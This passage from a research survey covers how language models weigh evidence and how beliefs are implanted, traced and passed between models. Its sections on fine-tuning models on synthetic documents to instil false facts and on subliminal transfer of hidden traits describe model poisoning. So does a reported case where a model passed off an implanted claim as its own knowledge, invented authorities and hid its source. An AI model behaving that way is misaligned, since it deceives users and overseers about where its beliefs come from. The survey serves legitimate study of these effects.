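The result doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, so a full record of the tosses and a summary of the counts are the same evidence for this observer.

After $m$ more tosses with $j$ heads, the prediction becomes $(k+j+1)/(n+m+2)$. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both start with a prediction of 0.5. If each then sees twelve heads in sixteen more tosses, the first moves to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second to 33/58, or about 0.57.

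A language model may not follow this rule, so Li and colleagues estimate the weight from its answers. They vary the proportion of heads in the old evidence, π, and in the new tosses, κ, and fit the line

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa,$$

where $p_{\text{post}}$ is the model's answer after the new tosses and $c$ is a constant. The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence still affects the answer, and $S$ measures how much the new tosses do. The weight is

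$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For the ideal observer, $k = n\pi$ and $j = m\kappa$, so the prediction is $(1 + n\pi + m\kappa)/(n+m+2)$. This gives $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$, and therefore $w = n$. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82, or about 0.78, $S$ is 16/82, or about 0.195, and $w$ is 64.

An experimenter can recover these numbers from the answers alone. Suppose 16 of the 64 old tosses were heads. The ideal observer predicts 21/82 (0.256) if four of the sixteen new tosses are heads, and 29/82 (0.354) if twelve are. The answer rises by 0.098 when κ rises by 0.5, so $S$ is 0.195. Changing the old tosses while keeping the new ones fixed gives $a$ in the same way.

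Using the ratio of the slopes is helpful because some models avoid extreme answers. If a model moved all its answers halfway towards 0.5, $a$ and $S$ would both halve, so its weight would stay the same.

### What 64 tosses were worth

Li and colleagues applied this method to nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion weights. They set up beliefs with four kinds of text: a record of tosses, a summary of the counts, a source's opinion and past accuracy, and an instruction to assume a certain probability. They then usually added sixteen new tosses, with either four or twelve heads.

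Li and colleagues' most direct test compared records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other. After the same 16 new tosses, the estimates usually diverged. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started from a summary as when it had started from a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far when it had started from a record. The estimate moved similarly in both cases only in Qwen3-32B, and only when the question was about the next toss.

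Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 observations as a record and between 9 and 151 as a summary. These are the weights for five of the models, named with their size in billions of weights:

| Model | Record, heads expected in 100 tosses | Summary, heads expected in 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
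| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Larger models did not give weights closer to 64 observations. When asked about the next toss, the three largest gave records and summaries similar weights, but these were equivalent to only 21 to 32 observations. When asked the other question, Qwen3-235B gave a summary 2.9 times the weight of a record, while Qwen3.5-397B gave a summary less than half the weight of a record.

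Before running the larger local models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. They predicted that the question and the form of the evidence would affect the weight, and this was correct in five of six checks. Their predictions about exactly how these would affect it were correct in only three of the eight checks they could carry out, so results from one model are a poor guide to the details in another.

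Whether a model changed its answer at all could depend on the question. After a source had given a probability, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise its expected number of heads in a hundred tosses when it saw sixteen new tosses. But when Li and colleagues asked about the next toss, it gave the source's probability as much weight as 54 observations. The layout also mattered. New tosses did not affect this model's continuation if they were on the same line as the old record, but if they began on a new line, the model responded almost twice as strongly as an ideal observer would.

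Li and colleagues suggest that a model rereads the text and makes a new estimate each time it answers, rather than keeping a count of the evidence, and that the belief's weight depends on what it picks up from the text. To test this, they hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record in Llama-3.1-8B. The influence of the old proportion dropped to 34 percent of its previous level and the weight to 29 percent, although the model could still use the first 48 tosses when processing the last 16. This fits their explanation, but the model could still store the weight somewhere that the test didn't reach.

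The models' written reasoning is better evidence for the explanation. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether the model had seen a record or a summary. The answers depended on the written counts even when these were wrong. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41 percent instead of 42. Qwen3.8-27B produced 183 traces in which a miscount should have changed the answer, and the answer followed the model's own count in 179 of them.

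A source's opinion includes no tosses for the model to count. After reasoning, the three models treated the opinion as worth only 3 to 9 observations, and they used different rules. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used the new tosses alone, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. A receiver that reads "the sender gives this 0.8" likewise has no observations to count, so two receivers could treat the same message quite differently.

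Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models outside the main group of nine. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, treated a record of 64 tosses as worth 67 to 72 observations and a summary as worth 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as worth 58 to 66. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and outsiders can't see what any of the three computed before replying, so the good results may come from the same kind of counting.

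### Beliefs installed by steering

Researchers can also change a model's answer by adding numbers to its activations, which is called *steering*. Li and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations for coin-toss records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent. They then added or subtracted this difference once at the last few positions of a sixteen-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the continuation by roughly as much as changing the record itself.

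The change didn't last once the models saw new evidence. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 percent of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, while real records kept 42 and 43 percent of their influence. A passage of the same length about a town library left the change in place, which shows that the new tosses undid it, not just the extra text.

Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently from the other two models. When Li and colleagues wrote the change at sixteen positions, 40 percent of it remained after the new tosses, compared with 29 percent for a real record. This might be because most of the model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text. But the model is also newer than the others, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

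They also tried to install weight alone, by adding the difference between the activations for 64-toss and 8-toss records to those for a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 observations, while the long one was worth 17. A developer could therefore steer the receiver to give the sender's 0.8, but the receiver could still abandon the claim much sooner than the sender would.

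### From one model to a pair

The coin experiments compare different ways of giving the same model a belief about the chance of heads, all through the prompt or steering. They did not test the method on two models with beliefs from training, so its use there is an inference. Other researchers have tested how deeply models hold invented facts after training, but Li and colleagues did not measure weight in such cases. They propose fine-tuning two models to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the probability, and then comparing how fast each changes its answer.

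*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) makes the closest existing comparison between models. It gave several models the same evidence and measured how far each moved from its starting belief. After sixteen pieces of evidence, the odds on the true answer had grown by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. This difference alone can't show whether Claude Opus 5 held its starting belief more firmly or found the evidence less convincing.

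An experiment on the sender and the receiver would have to separate these possibilities, and it would need a different kind of claim from the lighthouse date. Suppose the harbour log of 1953 is three times as likely to list the light as working if it really was working. An ideal observer who knows this and sees that entry divides the odds on the closure by three. Odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, become 4 to 3, or about 0.57, whether the original belief came from one travel article or four newspaper reports. The two beliefs would change by different amounts only if the log also changed how much the observer trusted the older sources, for instance by giving evidence that the travel writer had been careless.

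Beliefs about rates are more like the coin example. The experimenter could ask what share of the lighthouses on various coasts had lost their keepers by 1950, and keep the questions on which the two models agree under every way of asking. Each model would then read descriptions of sixteen more lighthouses on the same coast, of which four had lost their keepers in one version and twelve in the other.

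The experimenter can't vary what the models learned in training, so the slope $a$ is unavailable. But Li and colleagues give a formula for the weight of an ideal observer's prior that needs only $S$:

$$w_0 = m\,\frac{1-S}{S}.$$

Suppose both models start at 0.5. The sender answers 0.42 after one version and 0.58 after the other, while the receiver answers 0.475 and 0.525. Dividing the difference between each model's two answers by 0.5 gives an $S$ of 0.32 for the sender and 0.10 for the receiver. The sender's belief would then be worth 34 lighthouses and the receiver's 144.

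Unlike the ratio, this formula would make a model that avoids extreme answers, or pays little attention to documents, appear to hold its beliefs more firmly than it does. As a control, the experimenter could invent a coast and give both models the same record of 64 lighthouses there, varying the share without keepers. This would allow the full calculation with $a$ and $S$. If the models differ on the invented coast too, at least part of the difference comes from how they use evidence in the prompt. If they differ only on the real coast, the cause is more likely what they learned in training.

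The experimenter should run the test both with and without reasoning, and include choices as well as stated shares. Reasoning may help less than it did with the coin, because a model can count tosses in its prompt but usually can't count the documents behind something it learned in training. Even if the sender's and receiver's beliefs changed by the same amount, they could rest on different evidence, because copies of one source may make a model's belief as hard to change as independent sources would.

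## Tracing beliefs to training data and passing them on by training

To find out whether a model's belief about the lighthouse comes from one travel article or several independent reports, an experimenter can search the training text, estimate how much each document affected the model's answer, or train models on collections of text that differ in a known way.

### From the answer back to the text

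Outsiders can search a model's training text only if the developer has released it, as the developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus did. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds training documents that contain exact phrases from a model's output. A search for the lighthouse might turn up forty copies of the travel article and two newspaper reports. The experimenter would then know which island the writers meant and how many separate accounts the model could have learned from.

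However, the search can't show that any of these documents affected the answer. The model may have learned the date from an article in another language, or guessed it from the closing dates of other lighthouses on the same coast. Even if the search finds nothing, the training text may contain the date, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

*Influence estimates* try to measure the effect on the answer. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log odds that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the closure before 1950, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on document $z$, which is higher the worse the model predicts its text. If training used $n$ documents and found the weights that minimize their average loss, then $z$ contributes approximately

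$$I(z) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

to the log odds. The vector $-\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which a change of the weights would improve the prediction of $z$ fastest. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse shrinks changes that would spoil the model's predictions of its other training text. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ gives the effect on the answer. If $I(z)$ is 0.5, retraining without $z$ should take a probability of 0.8 down to about 0.71.

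$H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that a text's estimated influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order.

Copies cause a problem because the formula estimates the effect of removing one document. Removing one of forty copies may barely change the answer, even if removing all forty would lower it from 0.8 to 0.4. The experimenter should therefore group the copies first, although the approximation gets worse as the group gets larger. A document can also have a high influence without being a ground for the belief, since it may only have taught the model how people write about closures.

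In controlled training, the experimenter trains two models in the same way except that one never sees the travel article. If the model with the article gives 0.8 and the one without it gives 0.3, and the gap persists when the training is repeated with different random seeds, the article caused the difference. Removing text from pre-training requires retraining a large model from the beginning, so researchers usually add documents to a finished model instead. This shows that the documents can produce a belief, but not that similar documents produced the belief the sender already had.

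### Training on invented facts

Invented facts are useful for such experiments because a model is unlikely to have learned them anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were about events shortly before or after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends. Others were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

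For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true. The language model then planned, wrote and revised documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. Slocum and colleagues put a tag at the start of each of 40,000 such documents, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Without the tags and web pages, Llama brought up the invented fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

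They compared this method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, with two others. One presented the false claim as true in a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation), using the most effective of twenty prompts. The other, AlphaEdit, calculates changes to the weights that replace one association with another, such as changing the temperature associated with baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

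Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, the degree to which an invented fact behaves like something the model learned in pre-training, by testing three properties:

- **Generality.** The model should use the fact in tasks that depend on it indirectly. After learning the false baking temperature, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The belief should survive scrutiny. The tests included telling the model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and having another model argue against it over four turns.
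- **Internal representations.** The model's activations for the invented fact should resemble its activations for true statements.

AlphaEdit did poorly on generality, whereas prompts and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false claims in indirectly related tasks, though less so for the least plausible claims. When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Slocum and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B examine its false beliefs critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, but none of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened those beliefs.

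Still, a model could pass one test and fail another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most invented facts as true, whether the model got them from a prompt or from synthetic documents. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted twenty false and twenty true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added twenty facts that they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of these facts and tested them on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the false facts, but among those implanted with synthetic documents, they missed all the facts about events after the cutoff and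 three of the five about events before it.

A probe can detect an invented fact without showing that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on the wording of the synthetic documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested models trained on five false facts, including the ones about cakes and Roman concrete. Measures meant to reduce the traces that training left in the models also affected how far the models accepted the facts. Both findings suggest a limit of controlled training, because a belief that researchers install may look different inside the model from the same belief learned in pre-training.

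The depth of a belief is also a poor guide to the evidence behind it. All 40,000 documents about a claim derived from one invented description, so the model had no independent support for a belief that could persist through a debate. Training on different kinds of documents produced better generalization than training on paraphrases of the description. Forty copies of the travel article might therefore produce a shallower belief than forty original articles that all relied on it, although the evidence would be the same.

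### Effects on other beliefs

Training a model on false documents can affect more than the beliefs those documents concern. A truth probe applied to Llama 3 8B gave true statements an average probability of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training the model on documents asserting any one of three egregiously false claims reduced the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on each of two sets of ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged, at 0.88 and 0.89, which suggests that the falsehoods caused the drop. But training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so part of the effect may come from any large change in the kind of text. The results are also uncertain because the test used only forty statements.

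*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports related damage from a different test, which asked models whether things such as Hogwarts or an invented river were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

They instead trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document came after a tag containing the fact it assumed, and the training covered about a thousand facts. The model kept most of the original's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if it agreed with the fact and never named the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after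 training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The beliefs held up less well under repeated objections than those of models each fine-tuned on a single fact.

Someone might use this method to share beliefs by putting the sender's claim in the receiver's tag. The receiver would present the claim as its own knowledge. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. A receiver that did this with the lighthouse date would conceal where the date came from. Sutradhar and Roger propose the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for models in ordinary use. They tried further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, but point out that this might teach it to hide the source without changing what it believes.

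### Beliefs that the training text doesn't state

The documents in these experiments stated or assumed the claims that the models learned. Training text can also convey a belief by showing how someone who holds it reacts. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with six beliefs about the self: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They took these from Aaron Beck's theory of how such beliefs shape a person's thoughts, which cognitive behavioural therapy draws on.

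For each belief, they trained ten models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that named a belief occurred in at most 1.2 percent of the replies. They then asked the models to choose between replies on matters the training hadn't covered, such as what to do next, what to remember and how to explain an event. In every model, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an initial 16.7 percent. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this shift. A general change towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of it, although models trained on the "unlovable" reactions moved further towards "worthless" than towards "unlovable".

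The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 22.0 points when the model learned the reactions as its own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences described the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Labelling beliefs as someone else's reduced their effect on the model but didn't eliminate it. If a developer trains a receiver on text headed "the sender believes", the receiver may still adopt some of the sender's beliefs as its own.

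These results concern attitudes to the self, and Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence. Much of the shift also didn't depend on the situation. After they corrected for how likely a model was to choose each reply in a neutral context, the shift fell to 6.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The results don't yet show that a few hundred sentences can pass on a factual belief about a lighthouse in the same way.

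### A different belief, missing knowledge or a different reading

Models sometimes choose "I don't know" on questions they can answer, which complicates any comparison of what two models know. Wu and colleagues gave factual questions with "I don't know" as an option to models trained to be "incapable" and models trained to be "capable". On questions that both versions answered correctly without this option, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. An experimenter might mistake this for a difference in knowledge.

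The opposite mistake can happen with models whose training text ends at different times. Slocum and colleagues took real events from after Llama's cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote accounts in which they hadn't happened. Before Llama was trained on these accounts, it declined to answer about half the time because the events came after its cutoff. When it did answer, its answer often matched the invented account, because the real events were surprising and the reasonable guess was that things would stay as they were. Comparing Llama with a model trained on newer text would have made this guess look like a contrary belief.

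A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to use it when the question comes in another language. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five reasoning models on two sets of questions about local matters, such as a monastery in Serbia. Both sets cover facts chosen as likely to occur in only one or a few languages in a model's training text. They compared accuracy across the languages of the questions, controlling for the difficulty of each set and how well each model understood each language. A correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely when the question and the source used the same script. After they controlled for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were the same or belonged to the same family.

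Part of the problem was recognizing names. Bandarkar and colleagues began three models' reasoning with the name of the key person or place in its original language. Compared with using the same opening without the name, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. Training two models to consider how a name might have been transliterated also brought modest gains, although this training targeted reasoning and wasn't meant to supply the facts. At least some of the missing answers must therefore have been in the weights already. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that rare names may also lack a settled transliteration, which might make the translated question unclear.

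Suppose the island in the lighthouse example is Greek, and the receiver learned about it from Greek newspapers. If the receiver gives 0.5 when asked in English, the experimenter could add the island's name in Greek letters. A move towards 0.8 would show that the receiver had the relevant knowledge but hadn't connected it with the English name. Next, the experimenter could replace "out of service" with "the lamp stopped burning for good". If the models disagree only on the original wording, they interpreted it differently. If the receiver still disagrees with the sender, gives the same later date across paraphrases and draws the right conclusions from it, it probably has a different belief. If its answers change between paraphrases, or it accepts any date the question mentions, that suggests it is guessing.

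Comparing commercial models from different countries is harder because their developers also choose different examples and rewards for post-training. A controlled study would train copies of one model on text from different countries or decades, then give them all identical post-training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* took a similar approach, fine-tuning models on either liberal or conservative conversations. The models differed less on questions that were less similar to those conversations, although the training still influenced them on a task that tested for gender bias. Models whose sources disagree about politics might therefore still be able to share most of their beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as lighthouses.

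### Why more text need not bring agreement

One might expect two models to agree eventually if each learned from enough text. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a precise version of this idea in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Let $P$ and $Q$ be two observers' probabilities for an endless series of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ Suppose that $Q$ gives probability zero to every event to which $P$ gives probability zero. Then, apart from a technical condition on $P$, the observer with probabilities $Q$ is certain that

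$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0$$

as $n$ grows, where $A$ can be any event in the rest of the series. The observers' predictions about everything still to come will therefore become arbitrarily close. If $P$ also gives probability zero to whatever $Q$ does, both observers are certain of this.

The two observers can start with different priors, but neither may rule out what the other considers possible. Someone who is certain that exactly 90 percent of a coast's lighthouses had lost their keepers by 1950 will never come to believe that the figure was 50 percent. Both observers must also see the same observations and revise their probabilities by the rules of conditional probability. The theorem sets no general limit on how long their beliefs may take to converge.

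Two models trained on separately filtered collections don't see the same observations. Imagine an archive with one report on each of a coast's lighthouses, half of which had lost their keepers by 1950. The table shows four observers' probabilities that the next lighthouse had lost its keepers. Two of them read the whole archive. One starts with the uniform prior from the coin example, and the other with a prior that gives a probability of 0.9 and has the weight of ten reports. The other two, A and B, start with the uniform prior but read filtered collections. A's collection contains every report of a lighthouse without keepers but only a quarter of the others, and B's is the reverse.

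| Reports in the archive | Whole archive, uniform prior | Whole archive, prior of 0.9 | A's filtered collection | B's filtered collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The observers who read the whole archive come to agree, even though their initial beliefs were far apart. A and B start in agreement but diverge, and each grows more confident as it reads more text. Each predicts its own collection very well, since 80 percent of the reports A sees do describe lighthouses without keepers. Their mistake is to treat the collection as a fair sample of the coast. A language model could make the same mistake, because pre-training rewards it for predicting the text that the developer's filters let through.

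A could correct its estimate if it had a description of the filter. If the archive holds 8,000 reports, A's collection contains 4,000 reports of lighthouses without keepers and 1,000 of lighthouses with them. Multiplying the 1,000 by four restores the true share of one half. But A can't infer the filter from the collection alone, because an unfiltered archive from a coast where 80 percent of the lighthouses had lost their keepers would look the same.

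Models trained on differently filtered data can still reach the same belief. If both developers removed reports at random, or for reasons unconnected with keepers, both observers' estimates would approach 0.5 even though they had read different reports. Language models can also fail to agree because training doesn't revise probabilities as the theorem assumes. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when claims in the training text conflict, models may favour the more frequent one, so a much-copied error in one collection could outweigh a better source that both collections contain.

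### Passing beliefs on by distillation

Distillation avoids the need for similar training text by training the receiver on the sender's output. Researchers call the sender the *teacher* and the receiver the *student*. If both models use the same set of tokens, the developer can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. At each position in a text, this training reduces

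$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The sum is zero when the two agree. A developer who has only the teacher's text must train the student on the words the teacher happened to produce.

Suppose the teacher answers the lighthouse question with "yes" with a probability of 0.8 and "no" with a probability of 0.2. A student that matches these probabilities exactly will also give "yes" a probability of 0.8. If the student learns instead from a hundred answers that the teacher sampled from these probabilities, about eighty will be "yes", and the student should end up near 0.8. But if the teacher always gives its most probable answer, all hundred will be "yes", and the student may become almost certain of it.

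None of these students learns that the teacher's 0.8 came from a travel article. The students may also give the belief a different weight than the teacher does, since that depends on what each student learned before and how long the developer trains it. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that training a student on varied documents that assume the claim would help it use the belief in other tasks. This training would also make the belief harder to correct if the travel article turned out to be wrong.

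### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning could pass on traits that the developer never meant to share. In the original 2025 experiments, as Anthropic describes them, researchers gave a teacher model a trait by prompting or fine-tuning, then had it produce number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning. They removed explicit references to the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining data. A preference for owls could pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

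A common origin matters because of how training changes weights. Suppose the teacher and student both started with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait came from a small change $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One small training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by

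$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It follows that

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student can't move away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), proved a result of this kind. For a student with other starting weights, the derivatives are different and the argument fails.

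The movement may be too small to affect behaviour, so a common origin isn't enough in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on 10,000 number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of this set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

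The effect also depended on context. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a student of the wolf-loving teacher with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before training. Under Qwen's usual system prompt, the trained student mentioned them in 0.9 percent. Since the preference disappeared when the system prompt changed, it is hardly a belief that the model holds across its answers and choices.

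In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that one vector added to the student's activations carries the trait. This fits Nief and colleagues' finding that, at ranks below 64, the main direction of the LoRA update alone reproduced most of the effect.

Other experiments did produce transfer between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B answer open-ended questions with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Reagan. They removed every answer that mentioned the subject explicitly or implicitly, and fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and Gemma 3 4B on the rest. All three developed a preference for the subject. A reader replied that this was better called "subtle generalization", and that "subliminal learning" should mean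 only effects that don't transfer between models.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the results may also differ because the studies used different kinds of text. Lists of numbers have no meaning that a model from another family could interpret, whereas answers to open-ended questions can express an attitude through their examples and tone, even after filtering. The reactions to late buses in Wu and colleagues' study also conveyed beliefs that the text rarely named. This explanation may not cover every case, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reported transfer between models with different starting weights.

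An experimenter could test whether a date can pass between models in the same way by collecting the sender's answers to questions about other subjects before and after teaching it an invented closing date. The experimenter would then remove every reference to lighthouses, islands and dates, and train a separate copy of the receiver on each set of answers. If only the copy trained on the later answers favoured the invented date, and this happened again with other dates, something in the remaining text must have passed the belief on.

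## Handing written reasoning to another model

A developer can also put the sender's reasoning trace into the receiver's context without changing the receiver's weights. Suppose the sender's trace about the naval beacon ends with the claim that the light went out of service before 1950. If the receiver then agrees, it may have followed the argument, copied the last line, or been going to give that answer without the trace. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart. They need questions with known answers, so they have mostly used mathematics problems, medical calculations and logic puzzles.

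### Isolating the reasoning

Reasoning models write their traces between two special markers and give the final answer after the second one. An experimenter can therefore put the sender's text between the receiver's markers and let the receiver continue from there. Nothing in the receiver's context indicates that another model wrote the text.

To find out what the trace contributes, the experimenter runs the receiver on the same questions with different text between the markers:

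| Text between the markers | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the receiver can answer without written reasoning |
| The receiver's own trace | What the receiver achieves alone in normal use |
| A second trace by the receiver for the same question | How much the receiver's answers vary from one attempt to the next |
| The sender's complete trace | Whether the trace changes the answer, by whatever means |
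| The sender's trace without the sentences that state the answer | Whether the remaining text is enough |
| Growing portions of the sender's trace | At what point the trace becomes enough |
| Reasoning about a different question | Whether irrelevant text in this position leads the receiver astray |

An experimenter can close an incomplete reasoning trace, so that the receiver must answer immediately, or leave it open, so that the receiver can add steps before answering. A forced answer depends mostly on what the trace already contains. Letting the receiver continue also tests whether the trace helps it finish the reasoning.

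A receiver may change its answer after reading the sender's trace simply because its answers vary from one run to the next, so it is important to compare that change with how often its answer changes when it writes a second trace of its own. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had five models answer medical questions twice, once always choosing the most probable next token and once choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Depending on the model, the two answers matched only about 20 to 50 percent of the time.

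### Accuracy and consistency

Let $A_r(x)$ be the answer that receiver $r$ gives to question $x$ after reading a trace, and let $a^*(x)$ be the correct answer. Over $N$ questions, the receiver's *accuracy* and its *consistency* with another receiver $s$ are

$$\text{acc}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[A_r(x)=a^*(x)], \qquad \text{con}_{r,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[A_r(x)=A_s(x)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Consistency counts every match, including matching mistakes. If the two receivers have accuracies $a$ and $b$, their consistency can lie anywhere between $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and $1-|a-b|$. When both are right 40 percent of the time, they may agree on every question or on none.

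Suppose two receivers give the correct closing dates for the same four of ten lighthouses, and different wrong dates for the other six. Both then read traces from a sender that gives correct dates for those four and wrong dates for the rest. If they adopt all the sender's dates, their consistency with each other rises from 40 to 100 percent, but their accuracy remains at 40 percent.

Pal and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave their five models shared traces for 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each of which asks for a clinical value based on a patient note. Another language model first deleted from the traces every sentence that stated an answer. With the shared traces, consistency between the models rose from 25 to 66 percent.

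Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. No shared trace raised the five models' average accuracy above about 0.42, and two models can't both be right more often than either is right alone. So, on average, a pair of models gave the same wrong answer to at least 24 percent of the questions.

The next table shows each model's accuracy when the stated answers were missing.

| Trace | Nemotron-1.5B | OpenThinker-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B |
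|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Receiver's own | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| From Nemotron-1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| From OpenThinker-7B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| From QwQ-32B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| From DAPO-32B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

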